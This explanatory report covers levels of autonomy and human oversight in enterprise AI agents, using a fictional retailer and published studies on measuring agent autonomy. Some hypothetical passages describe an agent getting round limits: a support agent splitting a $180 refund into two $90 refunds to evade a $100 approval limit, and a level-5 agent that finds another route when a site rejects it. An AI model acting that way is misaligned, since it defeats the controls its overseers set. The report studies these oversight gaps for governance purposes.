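# Degrees of autonomy in enterprise AI agents and the governance of partly autonomous systems

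## Agents, operations loops and automatic remediation in one organisation

An enterprise AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions, such as running code or changing a customer record, and carries them out through tools on an organisation's behalf. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes organisations that already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code for live products. These agents join older software that also acts without human approval, such as programs that restart a failed server and rules that reverse a forbidden setting. Little of this software runs with no human involvement at all. A company might let an agent issue small refunds alone but require a person to approve large ones. A system's degree of autonomy describes how work is divided between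 the software and people, and a firm with dozens of systems has to keep track of that division for each one.

There is no consensus on what makes something an AI agent, according to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a Singapore government agency's guidance for companies deploying them. The international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines an agent broadly as anything automated that senses its surroundings, reacts to them and acts in pursuit of its goals, which arguably includes a thermostat. Reid and colleagues look for a loop in which the system plans, acts and observes the outcome, but they grant that chess engines and rule-based automation also have such loops. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) requires the system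 to include at least one AI model. This narrower definition is more useful here because it separates agents from two older kinds of software that determine their actions quite differently.

### One retailer, four systems

Imagine an online retailer that sells household goods and runs four systems of these kinds.

| System | Kind | What it does without a person | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
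| Support agent | AI agent | Answers customers and issues refunds up to $100 | Decide on refunds above $100 |
| Server loop | Operations loop | Restarts failed servers and adds new ones when traffic rises | Set the targets; repair what a restart does not cure |
| Storage rule | Policy-driven remediation | Closes any storage folder that the public can read | Write the rule and its exceptions |
| Coding agent | AI agent | Changes the shop's software; each change goes live when the tests pass | Set the tasks and write the tests |

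Each of the four is a partial deployment, meaning a system in use that acts without people for some tasks or steps and relies on them for others. They differ in what determines this division. For the support agent it is a sum of money, and for the server loop it is the type of fault. For the storage rule it is timing, since people do their part before the rule runs.

The retailer is fictional, but the pattern is common. IMDA describes most enterprise agent systems as combining fixed rules with some autonomy. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

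### How each kind decides to act

The support agent runs on a large language model, the type of AI model behind chatbots. Suppose a customer writes that a $64 kettle arrived cracked. The model reads the message and its instructions, then requests a tool, such as the one that looks up orders. The surrounding software, called the harness, runs the tool and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes such a loop as running until it meets an exit condition, such as a reply without a tool request, an error or a maximum number of turns. The model chooses the steps as it goes, so a complaint about a late parcel would lead to different ones. OpenAI contrasts this with a rules engine, which works through a checklist, and gives refund approval as an example of a task full of exceptions that suits an agent better. The $100 limit, however,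 is a plain rule. The retailer's engineers put it in the harness, which holds any larger refund until a member of staff approves it. If they had only written the limit into the instructions, it would hold only as reliably as the model follows them.

The coding agent works in the same kind of loop. It edits files, runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again. A set of tests checks its work instead of a member of staff. Reid and colleagues point out that software suits this arrangement unusually well because a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. In law, they note, only a qualified practitioner can do the checking. Even in software, the tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

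An operations loop is software that repeatedly observes a technical system, compares it with a desired state and acts to close the gap, without any open-ended planning. *Controllers*, a documentation page for Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs software across many servers, uses the standard illustration of a thermostat. If the retailer's engineers declare that forty copies of the checkout program should be running and the loop counts thirty-eight, it starts two more, regardless of why the other two failed. The loop runs indefinitely because machines keep failing and traffic keeps changing.

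Policy-driven remediation automatically corrects anything that breaks a written rule. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a real counterpart to the retailer's storage rule, called *s3-bucket-public-read-prohibited*. It checks whether a storage folder's settings let the public read it, both when someone changes the configuration and at regular intervals. The retailer adds a repair that automatically closes any folder that fails the check. The repair closes a folder of product photographs that the marketing team meant to publish just as it closes a folder of customer addresses, unless a person has registered an exception.

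### Autonomy and what people confuse with it

Autonomy is the extent to which a deployed system operates without human involvement. Feng and colleagues use nearly the same definition, but they refer to the involvement of a user, which can be another AI system. If the retailer had a second agent approve refunds above $100, the support agent would be no more autonomous than before under their definition, even though no person would see any refund. The definition used here counts only human involvement, so the support agent would be more autonomous.

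Other definitions bring in freedom of choice. IMDA defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent can decide how to act towards a goal, which depends on how detailed its instructions are as well as on how much people take part. The storage rule has no such freedom, even though no person takes part when it closes a folder. ISO/IEC use a far stricter definition, under which a system is autonomous only if it can modify its own goal or intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight. None of the retailer's four systems meets that test. They are only automated, meaning that they function without human intervention under specified conditions. A vendor and an auditor using different definitions could therefore agree on every fact about a product and still disagree about whether it is autonomous.

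A task is automated if a machine performs it, whether or not the machine waits for a person first. AWS lets customers choose whether it waits. They can attach a repair to a rule in manual mode, where a person starts the repair, or in automatic mode, where a violation of the rule starts it. The same script runs in both modes, but after a switch from manual to automatic, repairs no longer need a person to start them.

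Agency is the range of actions available to a system. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day with a calculator as its only tool, which has low agency and high autonomy. Another agent might have many tools but stop to ask its user for feedback, which gives it more agency and less autonomy. IMDA calls agency "action-space" and ties it to the tools a system may use and its permissions on them, so permission to read a database gives a system less agency than permission to write to it. At the retailer, the support agent can look up orders, send messages and pay refunds. The coding agent can change almost anything the shop's software does.

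Capability is what a system can technically do, regardless of what its owner permits. Researchers mostly measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. For anyone considering deployment based on a good score, Reid and colleagues caution that in many settings a business needs the system to succeed consistently across repeated attempts, and that one success under given conditions is weak evidence that it will.

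Allowed autonomy is how far an organisation authorises a system to act without human involvement. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, distinguish it from capability in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They compare agents with employees who could do a task alone but must still seek approval, and describe two systems that the company deliberately allows less autonomy than they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could work through many steps unsupervised, but a person approves the consequential repairs because filling gaps carelessly can corrupt downstream systems. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year, and it only gives advice because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. The two cases show that a large company can run agents this way, but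 not that it loses less by doing so, since Zheng and colleagues do not compare them with the same systems left to act alone.

In Zheng and colleagues' scheme, the organisation assesses what a system can do and authorises at most that much. This is sensible for agents but fits the storage rule badly. The rule can do only one thing and would sit near the bottom of any ranking by capability, yet it acts day and night with nobody involved. Zheng and colleagues also say that a less capable system may get greater freedom within a tightly constrained scope, which describes the rule much better. The retailer lets the rule run unattended because its one action is narrow and staff can reopen a folder in a minute.

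The support agent is the opposite case. Its $100 limit reflects only how much money the retailer will risk without a person looking, since a model that can judge a claim about a $90 lamp can also judge one about a $110 lamp. The agent's autonomy in operation can also differ from what the retailer allows. If the harness checks each payment separately and the agent returns $180 as two refunds of $90, the agent has acted alone on a sum the retailer meant to reserve for staff. An agent that passes half its small refunds to staff operates with less autonomy than the retailer allows, which may or may not be a problem.

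### Prior approval and monitoring

Under prior approval, a person must agree before the system acts, as with the support agent's large refunds. Under monitoring, a person watches the system act and can intervene, as when an engineer follows the shop's error rates after each of the coding agent's releases, ready to restore the previous version. An engineer who reads the storage rule's log the next morning is doing neither, because by then the folder has been shut for hours and the engineer can only reopen it.

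Real arrangements mix the two. IMDA describes a range from a person approving every action to a person merely observing. In between is an agent that needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. The retailer's refund limit works this way. The observer at the far end, in Feng and colleagues' scheme, has only activity logs and an emergency off-switch for control.

Approval takes staff time on every case, and IMDA concedes that continuous oversight of every agent's work becomes impractical at scale. Feng and colleagues worry that reviewers may disengage and approve whatever appears on the screen. Monitoring takes less staff time per action but may catch problems too late. It works best for reversible actions, whose effects can be undone with acceptable effort and expense. Zheng and colleagues class a coding agent's change to a stored code base as reversible and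 an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process as irreversible. The retailer's coding agent falls somewhere in between because its changes go live. Engineers can quickly restore the previous code, but they cannot recall emails that the new code has already sent to customers.

### Three questions about the retailer

How autonomous these systems are depends on the cases they handle as well as their permissions. If nearly everything in the shop costs less than $100, the support agent handles almost every refund alone. If the retailer starts selling furniture, the same agent under the same limit will need approval for many more refunds.

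OpenAI recommends human oversight for large refunds and other high-risk actions until confidence in the agent's reliability grows, which would make the $100 limit temporary. A higher limit next year would give one agent more autonomy. It is much less clear whether the four systems together are leading to a business that largely runs itself. Mark Smith of ISG Research, an analyst firm, argues, without supporting data, that autonomy does not emerge from isolated deployments. In his view, a company that lays AI over its old processes gets "automation theater".

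Can anyone govern and explain many such systems together? Suppose the coding agent changes how the shop delivers gift cards and puts the card images in a publicly readable folder. The images load, so the tests pass and the change goes live. The storage rule then closes the folder because it is public. Customers who have paid for gift cards cannot open them and keep reloading the page, so the server loop adds servers to handle the traffic. These customers also write to support, where the support agent refunds each of them $25 or $50. Every system has stayed within its permissions, but no person has approved any of these actions. Who at the retailer should have been able to stop them, and who could explain afterwards why they happened?

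## What a level of autonomy describes

A level of autonomy is a step on a scale that ranks systems by how they divide work and decisions between people and software. Engineers drew up such scales decades before today's AI agents existed, and writers on agents have since adapted them or made their own. Some scales rank systems by what a person still decides and others by what the software has permission to do, so "level 3" can mean quite different things in two documents at the same company.

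### Ten levels, then four functions

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed ten levels of automation in a study of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. According to the later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they meant the levels to counter the view, popular at the time, that a system was either automated or not. The table paraphrases the version in common use today and applies it to a customer who wants the retailer to refund $180 for a broken coffee machine.

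| Level | What the computer does with the claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; a member of staff does all the work |
| 2 | Lists every possible response |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if a person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out after a set time unless a person vetoes it |
| 7 | Carries it out, then always informs a person |
| 8 | Carries it out and informs a person only on request |
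| 9 | Carries it out and informs a person only if its own program selects the case for reporting |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to people |

The retailer's large refunds are at level 5, because the harness holds each one until somebody approves it. A refund at level 6 would go out even if nobody responded. From level 7 to level 9, the computer always acts alone, and the levels differ only in what people learn afterwards. The scale therefore combines two separate matters, who decides and who finds out, in a single order.

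In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model that rates four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each of them to a different degree. The retailer's support agent comes out like this:

| Function | Refund up to $100 | Refund above $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: the agent reads the message and looks up the order | High: the same |
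| Analysing it | High: the agent judges whether the claim is sound | High: the same |
| Choosing an action | High: the agent decides | Middle: the agent recommends, a person decides |
| Carrying it out | High: the agent pays through a tool | High: the payment goes out once the person approves |

The two columns differ in one row. "Level 5" is a fair description of that row, but it leaves out the other three, including the fact that the agent supplied everything the approver knows about the case. Suppose the customer has already received a refund for the coffee machine under an older order number, and the agent did not look that up. The approver sees one order, one complaint and a recommendation to pay, and has no reason to refuse.

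A second retailer might have staff read the complaint, search the records and decide, with software only transferring the money. A person decides every refund there too. But if someone misses the earlier refund, the fault lies in the staff's own search, and the retailer would fix it by training them or giving them a better search screen. The first retailer would have to change what its agent looks up. Someone who knew only that "a person decides" at both retailers could not tell which fix was needed.

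### The analogy with cars

Many people know levels of autonomy from cars. SAE International, an engineers' association, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, while the driver keeps watching the road. A level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must take over when prompted. A level 4 car never needs the driver to take over within its conditions, and a level 5 car can drive wherever a person could. Moving from level 4 to level 5 only widens the range of places and weather in which the car works, and what people do during a trip stays the same.

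IFTF's *Who's in Control?*, a post from a forecasting institute, recommends these levels as a starting point for other autonomous machines because they organise questions about what the driver, the machine and its designers are each responsible for. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, follows that route for AI agents. Jim Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, deliberately copies the six-step structure:

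- At level 0 the AI only informs people.
- At level 1 a person approves each action.
- At level 2 a person approves a whole plan, and the AI then carries out its steps.
- At level 3 the AI acts alone inside set boundaries and refers everything else to a person.
- At level 4 people watch for anomalies and step in when something looks wrong.
- At level 5 the AI can set its own goals, which Reavis considers unfit for any company to deploy today.

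One level 3 boundary Reavis suggests is a $1,000 limit on the expenses an AI may approve, which is like the retailer's refund rule but with a higher limit.

The agent levels are only loosely based on the driving levels, even though the numbers match. A level 5 car still goes where its passenger tells it to, whereas a level 5 agent on Reavis's scale can choose its own goals. Driving is also a single job, and the person who may have to take over is sitting in the car, but the person responsible for an agent's refund decision may be in a meeting, with forty other requests waiting.

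### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues rank agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To show that this role is a design choice, they describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and working environment, would handle the same request at each level. The request is for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. We can make the same comparison for the retailer. Suppose a faulty batch of kettles has led to 300 complaints, and a support manager wants an agent to compensate the customers and recover the cost from the supplier.

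At level 1 the manager is the operator, who plans the work and goes through the complaints. The agent summarises a long message or drafts a reply on request. It may offer help unprompted, but it doesn't send or pay anything until the manager agrees. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for high-stakes expert work and for people still learning a skill.

At level 2 the manager is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the manager edits it, and they divide the complaints. The agent might answer customers whose kettles leak while the manager writes to those who report burns. They work from a shared record of progress, and the manager can rewrite any of the agent's replies or take over any of its cases.

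At level 3 the manager is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, and it asks the manager for knowledge and preferences, such as whether regular customers would rather have a new kettle than their money back. The manager can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to edit its replies directly or take a case away from it. The design problem at this level is deciding when the agent should consult the manager, because if it asks too late, it has already done the work the wrong way.

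At level 4 the manager is an approver. The agent contacts the manager only when it gets stuck, needs something like the password for the supplier's claims site, or reaches an action that requires consent. The manager can set those conditions beforehand. Level 4 differs from level 3 in how much is still undecided when the agent contacts the manager. A level 3 agent might ask what compensation would be fair, while a level 4 agent picks a $20 voucher and asks the manager to approve it.

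At level 5 the manager observes the agent through a log and can switch it off. If the claims site rejects the agent, the agent keeps trying or finds another route, perhaps by emailing the supplier. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see a better case for using these agents in closed test environments, or where the material is so complex that human input makes the result worse.

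A June 2025 paper placed Microsoft Copilot at level 1, Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4. It placed OpenAI's Operator at level 2, so the product's name does not indicate the role. Its level 5 examples were research projects, including Voyager, which plays Minecraft.

None of this ranks capability, which Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil likewise keep on a separate scale from permission.

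### Levels as permissions

An enterprise often has to decide what an agent may do to its records and money, which is a more basic question than the user's role. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (deVadoss, 2026) bases its scale on this question. An agent at L0 (observe) can retrieve and summarise information but changes nothing. At L1 (draft), it writes recommendations that a person carries out. At L2 (prepare), it prepares the action, for example by completing a refund form, and a person approves the submission. At L3 (bounded execute), it carries out reversible or low-risk actions within a policy and a budget. L4 (high-autonomy execute) covers high-impact work, and deVadoss allows it only if the company explicitly accepts the risk, monitors the agent continuously and has strong means of rolling back its actions.

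Here is how the retailer's support agent fares on the four scales that apply to it.

| Scale | What it ranks | Refund up to $100 | Refund above $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1–10 | Who decides, and what people learn | 7 or 8 | 5 |
| Reavis, 0–5 | How people authorise or supervise actions | 3 for the whole arrangement | 3 for the whole arrangement |
| Feng and colleagues, 1–5 | The user's role | 4 for the whole arrangement | 4 for the whole arrangement |
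| deVadoss, L0–L4 | Permitted actions and their stakes | L3 | L2 |

The scales by Reavis and by Feng and colleagues each include a level that allows for exceptions, so one number covers an agent that issues small refunds on its own and stops at large ones. The other two scales give small and large refunds separate numbers. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, small refunds score 7 if the system notifies staff and 8 if it only keeps a record they can look up.

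On deVadoss's scale, whether an agent reaches the top level depends on the stakes as well as on human involvement. If the retailer let the agent pay refunds of any size, the agent would probably move from L3 to L4, although people's involvement in a $60 refund would not change. Including the stakes is useful to a company deciding how much scrutiny an agent needs. But two agents with equally little human involvement can be at different levels, so the scale is a poor measure of autonomy in the sense of operating without people.

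### Cases that fit badly

The storage rule acts without human approval. It would rank near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, since it closes a public folder and staff find out only if they read the log. Feng and colleagues would not rate it because it contains no AI model, and deVadoss leaves out fixed workflow steps. These exclusions are reasonable for scales of AI agents, but they leave two of the retailer's four systems off both Feng's and deVadoss's scales.

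*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) offers a better way to describe the rule, by splitting autonomy into self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were less self-directed than self-sufficient, because a large team of engineers directed them closely to avoid an expensive failure. The storage rule, like a thermostat, has a good deal of both, but only within its narrow task. The retailer therefore could not infer from the rule's high level of autonomy that software is ready for a larger job.

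An agent that works for another agent can have a low level of autonomy without any human involvement. Suppose the support agent hands parcels damaged in transit to a claims agent, which seeks the support agent's approval before filing each claim with the courier. Since Feng and colleagues count another agent as a user, the claims agent is at level 1 even though no person sees any claim. A company could list a dozen such agents, all at low levels, and have very little human involvement in the system as a whole. Feng and colleagues remark that in a system made up only of level 1 agents, every agent would be waiting for instructions. If the dozen agents are getting work done, the company therefore needs to find out whether a person is giving the instructions.

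Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. For the support agent, that is the customer who writes in, not the staff member who approves the $180. For governance, it makes more sense to rate the agent by the role of the staff, as the table above does, because they can refuse a payment and are accountable for it.

Many products also span several levels, and Reavis leaves open whether a system should have one level or a different one for each capability. The support agent, for example, needs approval for large refunds but not for the messages it sends, so it can promise a customer $180 before anyone has agreed to pay. The staff member who reviews the request must then either approve it or break the shop's promise. A label such as "level 4, approver" is accurate but doesn't show this problem. Separate entries for payments and messages would at least show the mismatch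 to anyone reading the list.

Finally, the scales rank an arrangement as designed, so an agent keeps its level even if a member of staff approves every large refund within two seconds. The same money then reaches the same customers as it would with no approval step. Feng and colleagues see the same problem in safety tests that treat an agent as dangerous only if it can earn money entirely by itself. They argue that an agent needing one simple approval to do so carries similar risks. The scales don't measure how often real approvers behave like this, so that question needs separate evidence.

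### The dispute over levels

The US military tried to build systems around levels of autonomy long before companies had AI agents. The task force behind the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels, judged them counterproductive, and recommended that the Pentagon abandon levels. Developers had turned the levels into a roadmap, building the computer functions for one level and then the next, instead of starting from what a crew and its machines needed to achieve together. The task force traced most of these roadmaps to popular versions of Sheridan's work, so much of its complaint is about how other people used his taxonomy. The taxonomy itself was a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, and *Modeling Human–System Interaction* likewise denies that the 1978 paper was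 meant to guide design.

Some of this criticism applies to any list of levels, however. A mission involves many functions running at the same time, and people and computers can share each one differently, so a system can be at several levels at once. Levels also direct attention to the machine and away from the people around it. The task force described drone operations in which planners had expected 20 patrols, but commanders came to demand 85 around the clock. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol, and a rating of the aircraft alone would not have counted them.

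Instead of levels, the task force proposed recording who performs each function, for each rank from vehicle operator to mission commander and for each phase of a mission, along with the trade-offs in the design. One trade-off is between performing very well in expected conditions and coping with surprises. The retailer would describe an ordinary Tuesday separately from the day after a product recall, when complaints surge and the few people who can approve large refunds fall behind. Such a description is far more informative than a number, but it takes much longer to write, and few people outside the team would read it.

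Bradshaw and colleagues endorse the task force's recommendation and add that levels do not always have a clear order. An agent that pays refunds up to $100 and reports them only on request is at level 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. An agent that pays refunds of any size after giving staff an hour to object is only at level 6, but it could empty the company's account over a long weekend, when staff are away and can't object. Calling the second agent less autonomous hardly seems useful.

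Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, disagree about whether a system's level of automation predicts how well its operators will perform, especially when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether the existing data can support design decisions in complex workplaces, and doubt that levels help anyone design or operate highly automated systems. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, offers a fairly modest defence of the four-function model he helped to create. He argues that simplifying it in some respects and elaborating it in others can meet some of David Kaber's concerns about its use in design. This research has not established that an enterprise can use an agent's level to predict how well its staff will catch the agent's errors.

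The stronger defence of levels is that they help people assign duties. In Stanford CIS's *The Way We Talk About Autonomy Is a Lie, and That's Dangerous*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith describes the levels of driving automation as a carmaker's promise to the user that the system will do certain things under certain conditions. Reavis proposes duties within the company for each level. The owner of a business unit could approve a level 1 agent and review it once a year. A level 3 agent might need a formal review board. A level 4 agent might need an executive to accept the risk in writing, and reviews as often as every week. Reavis offers no results from companies that have tried this, but assigning duties this way requires only a rough ranking, and he wonders whether three levels would be enough.

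*Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, from MIT's AgeLab, proposes telling drivers only whether they are "driving" or "riding", at least until better education is available, because they are often confused about what they need to do in a partly automated car. The retailer could also use two labels, since a support worker on the evening shift mainly needs to know whether a refund will wait for a decision or go out without one. The Defense Science Board's objections are weak here as long as the label applies to a task. If the retailer labels the whole support agent "riding", the worker may reasonably assume that nothing in the queue needs attention and leave the customer with the broken coffee machine waiting until morning.

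## How the autonomy of deployed systems is measured

The retailer can assign its support agent a level of autonomy without examining any refunds, but measuring how much the agent does without people takes evidence. That evidence can come from the code around the model, the vendor's public documents, a survey of the team that built the agent, or event counts from its logs. Researchers have tried each method on real systems, and their results differ considerably because the methods measure different things. Code and documents show what an agent is allowed to do, surveys show what its builders say it does, and only usage records show what it did. Outsiders rarely see those records.

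### Reading the code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score an agent's autonomy without running it. They check the software around the model (here called the harness) for settings that determine what the agent can do and when it must stop and wait for a person. They tested the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. They rate each of five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. The table gives the lowest and highest levels for each attribute.

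| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Runs any code the model writes |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Full access to the internet and to the machine it runs on |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Agents interact with no set end |
| Human in the loop | Always consults a person | Never consults a person |
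| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs |

Cihon and colleagues group actions and environment under "impact" and the other three under "oversight". In this report's terms, impact mostly corresponds to agency, and oversight is closer to autonomy.

Scoring largely consists of finding the relevant line of code. AutoGen's setting for human input has three possible values. An agent set to "always" seeks input after every step and gets the lowest score of the three. One set to "terminate" consults a person only about when to stop and scores in the middle, while one set to "never" scores highest. Another setting determines whether code written by the model runs inside a container, which isolates it from the host machine.

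Three researchers scored ten applications this way and then agreed on consensus scores. Eight of the ten could run arbitrary code, and seven got the highest score for acting without human input. All had logs, a display for users, or both. One application, GPT-Academic, scored high on actions, environment and orchestration but low on the human-in-the-loop attribute, because it always consults its user. An average would have put it somewhere in the middle and hidden how much it involves the user.

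The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For actions, the kappa was only 0.30. Developers can write their own tools or add a second framework, and a search for AutoGen's settings won't necessarily find either. The method was therefore least reliable for assessing what an agent can do, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to spot dangerous agents before anyone runs them.

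Someone reading the support agent's harness would quickly find the $100 limit and might notice the loophole that lets two $90 refunds through. But the code doesn't show how many claims exceed $100 or whether staff read them before approving. Settings can also be misleading. AutoGen's "always" setting lets an agent continue after a delay if the developer has set up an automatic reply. An agent that talks to its user may also run many other agents that never do. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after each mouse click. They think the answer might depend on which actions require approval, which their three-step score doesn't record.

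Code inspection is inexpensive and happens before anything can go wrong, but the inspector needs access to the code.

### Reading public documents

Companies that buy agents often can't inspect them. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) cover 30 widely used products, 23 of them fully closed source. They recorded 45 facts about each product from websites, documentation, demos and published papers, up to the end of 2025. They opened accounts and tried demos where they could, but did not test how the agents behave. Seven of them divided the work by subject, so that one person handled each kind of fact across products, and at least one other person reviewed every entry.

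One way to rate a system's autonomy is by the user's role, on a five-level scale from operator (L1) to observer (L5). Most products span several levels. Chat assistants mostly sit at L1 to L3, since they act and then wait for the next message. Agents that operate a web browser sit at L4 to L5, and some don't let the user step in until the task is over.

While someone at the customer's company is building an enterprise agent, by choosing what triggers it and what it may do, the software only assists, at L1 to L2. The finished agent often runs at L3 to L5. An incoming email or a changed record starts it, and it may finish without anyone taking part. Staufer and colleagues name six platforms whose agents can work this way, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and IBM watsonx. On HubSpot's Breeze, actions require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background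 without it, so the deployed product reaches L5.

Staufer and colleagues recorded the most capable version of each agent that a customer could readily set up. The L5 rating for Breeze therefore describes an available configuration, and the index does not show how many customers use it. If the retailer had built its support agent on such a platform, the platform might well be rated L5 even though the retailer's own agent stopped at every refund above $100.

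The index also can't show how common less autonomous products are, because a product had to reach at least L2 to be included. It leaves out software that companies build for internal use and agents that do only one kind of job. The team found no information in the documents for 227 of the 1,350 entries, and only four of the 30 companies replied with substantive comments. The index does show that customers who rely on the autonomy level of the tool used to build an agent will badly underestimate the autonomy of the agent itself.

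### Asking the people who build agents

Builders describe much more restricted systems. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, focused on the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed systems. In the survey, 68% of systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Research prototypes ran considerably more steps.

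The interviews help explain the low numbers. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks beforehand. One insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each stage but can't change the order or pursue another goal. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in a sealed test environment with automatic checks on the results. Teams said they limited autonomy because they could not otherwise make the agents reliable enough.

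Every survey question was optional, and only 60 people answered the one about steps. With a random sample of that size, the 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. But the sample was not random, because Pan and colleagues recruited through conferences, online courses and professional networks. They acknowledge that people from their own circles are probably overrepresented. They also set out to study deployments that had worked, and companies whose agents ran for hours and caused problems may have been less willing to talk.

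A "step" is also a poor unit for comparing jobs. The support agent might settle the claim for a cracked $64 kettle without human help in five steps: read the message, look up the order, check for earlier refunds, pay and reply. A coding agent might take 200 steps and then need an engineer's help. Judged by number of steps, the coding agent would seem far more autonomous, even though only the support agent finished its job alone.

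Self-reports can fail in a more basic way, when the people answering don't record who did what. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven teams in one software organisation, found in one questionnaire that 32 of 33 respondents had an agent that could edit files, run commands or open changes for review. But when teams described automated workflows that ran regularly, their notes did not consistently record which action they had handed over, where someone had to approve it, or when a person stepped in. Such answers show that people use agents, but give little information about how autonomous those agents are.

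### Counting what happened

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) relies on records of use. Anthropic sells the coding agent Claude Code, so it can follow a session from start to finish. Its researchers measured turns, which begin when the agent starts working and end when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat from mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suggests that this was because the new users used the tool differently and people returning from holiday switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

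Agents thus became more autonomous over those months in only a very small group of turns, at least for a while. Those turns may matter most to a company worried about what agents do unsupervised. Duration is only a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn without any more human involvement, and an engineer may have watched all of a 45-minute turn.

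Anthropic also compared users by experience. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can choose to approve all actions automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic attributes this pattern to users moving from approving actions in advance to monitoring them.

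That is plausible, and it shows why counting interruptions alone is a bad idea, because experienced users' agents would look less autonomous. But the figures don't follow a typical person over time. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted their agents to be more independent from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which would need more corrections.

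Claude Code also ends some turns early itself. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason it stopped itself, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. A measure of human involvement that counts only interruptions would miss these stops.

### What 998,481 tool calls can tell us

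Anthropic could see much less of other companies' agents, which reach its models through a public programming interface (API), because it cannot reliably join their separate requests into one session. It therefore randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single requests by the model to use a tool, and had Claude classify each one from the surrounding instructions and conversation. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

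Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, those that found no human involvement were nearly always correct, but some found involvement where there was none. Text written by a person can be present even when no one is supervising the agent. For example, an agent that moderates product reviews reads text written by customers, but they aren't overseeing its work. Errors like this raise the estimate and are almost never offset by errors in the other direction, so the true share of human involvement should be 73% or less.

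However, Claude could only judge what was in the transcript. For example, the support agent might request a $180 payment that the retailer's harness holds until someone approves it. Anthropic's records would include the request but not the approval, which happens later on the retailer's own systems, so the call may well look unattended. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see such later review. The 73% is an upper bound on involvement visible in the transcripts, and the share of calls that a person checked at some point could be higher.

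The 0.8% figure may also understate how many cases include an irreversible action, because it is a share of calls. To settle the kettle claim, the support agent may make four calls that a person can undo or that change nothing, and then one that sends an email. If it handled every case this way, only a fifth of its calls would be irreversible, but every case would end with one. In the sample, 0.8% is about 8,000 calls, though some may have been tests, since Anthropic can't always tell a real trade or break-in from a simulated one.

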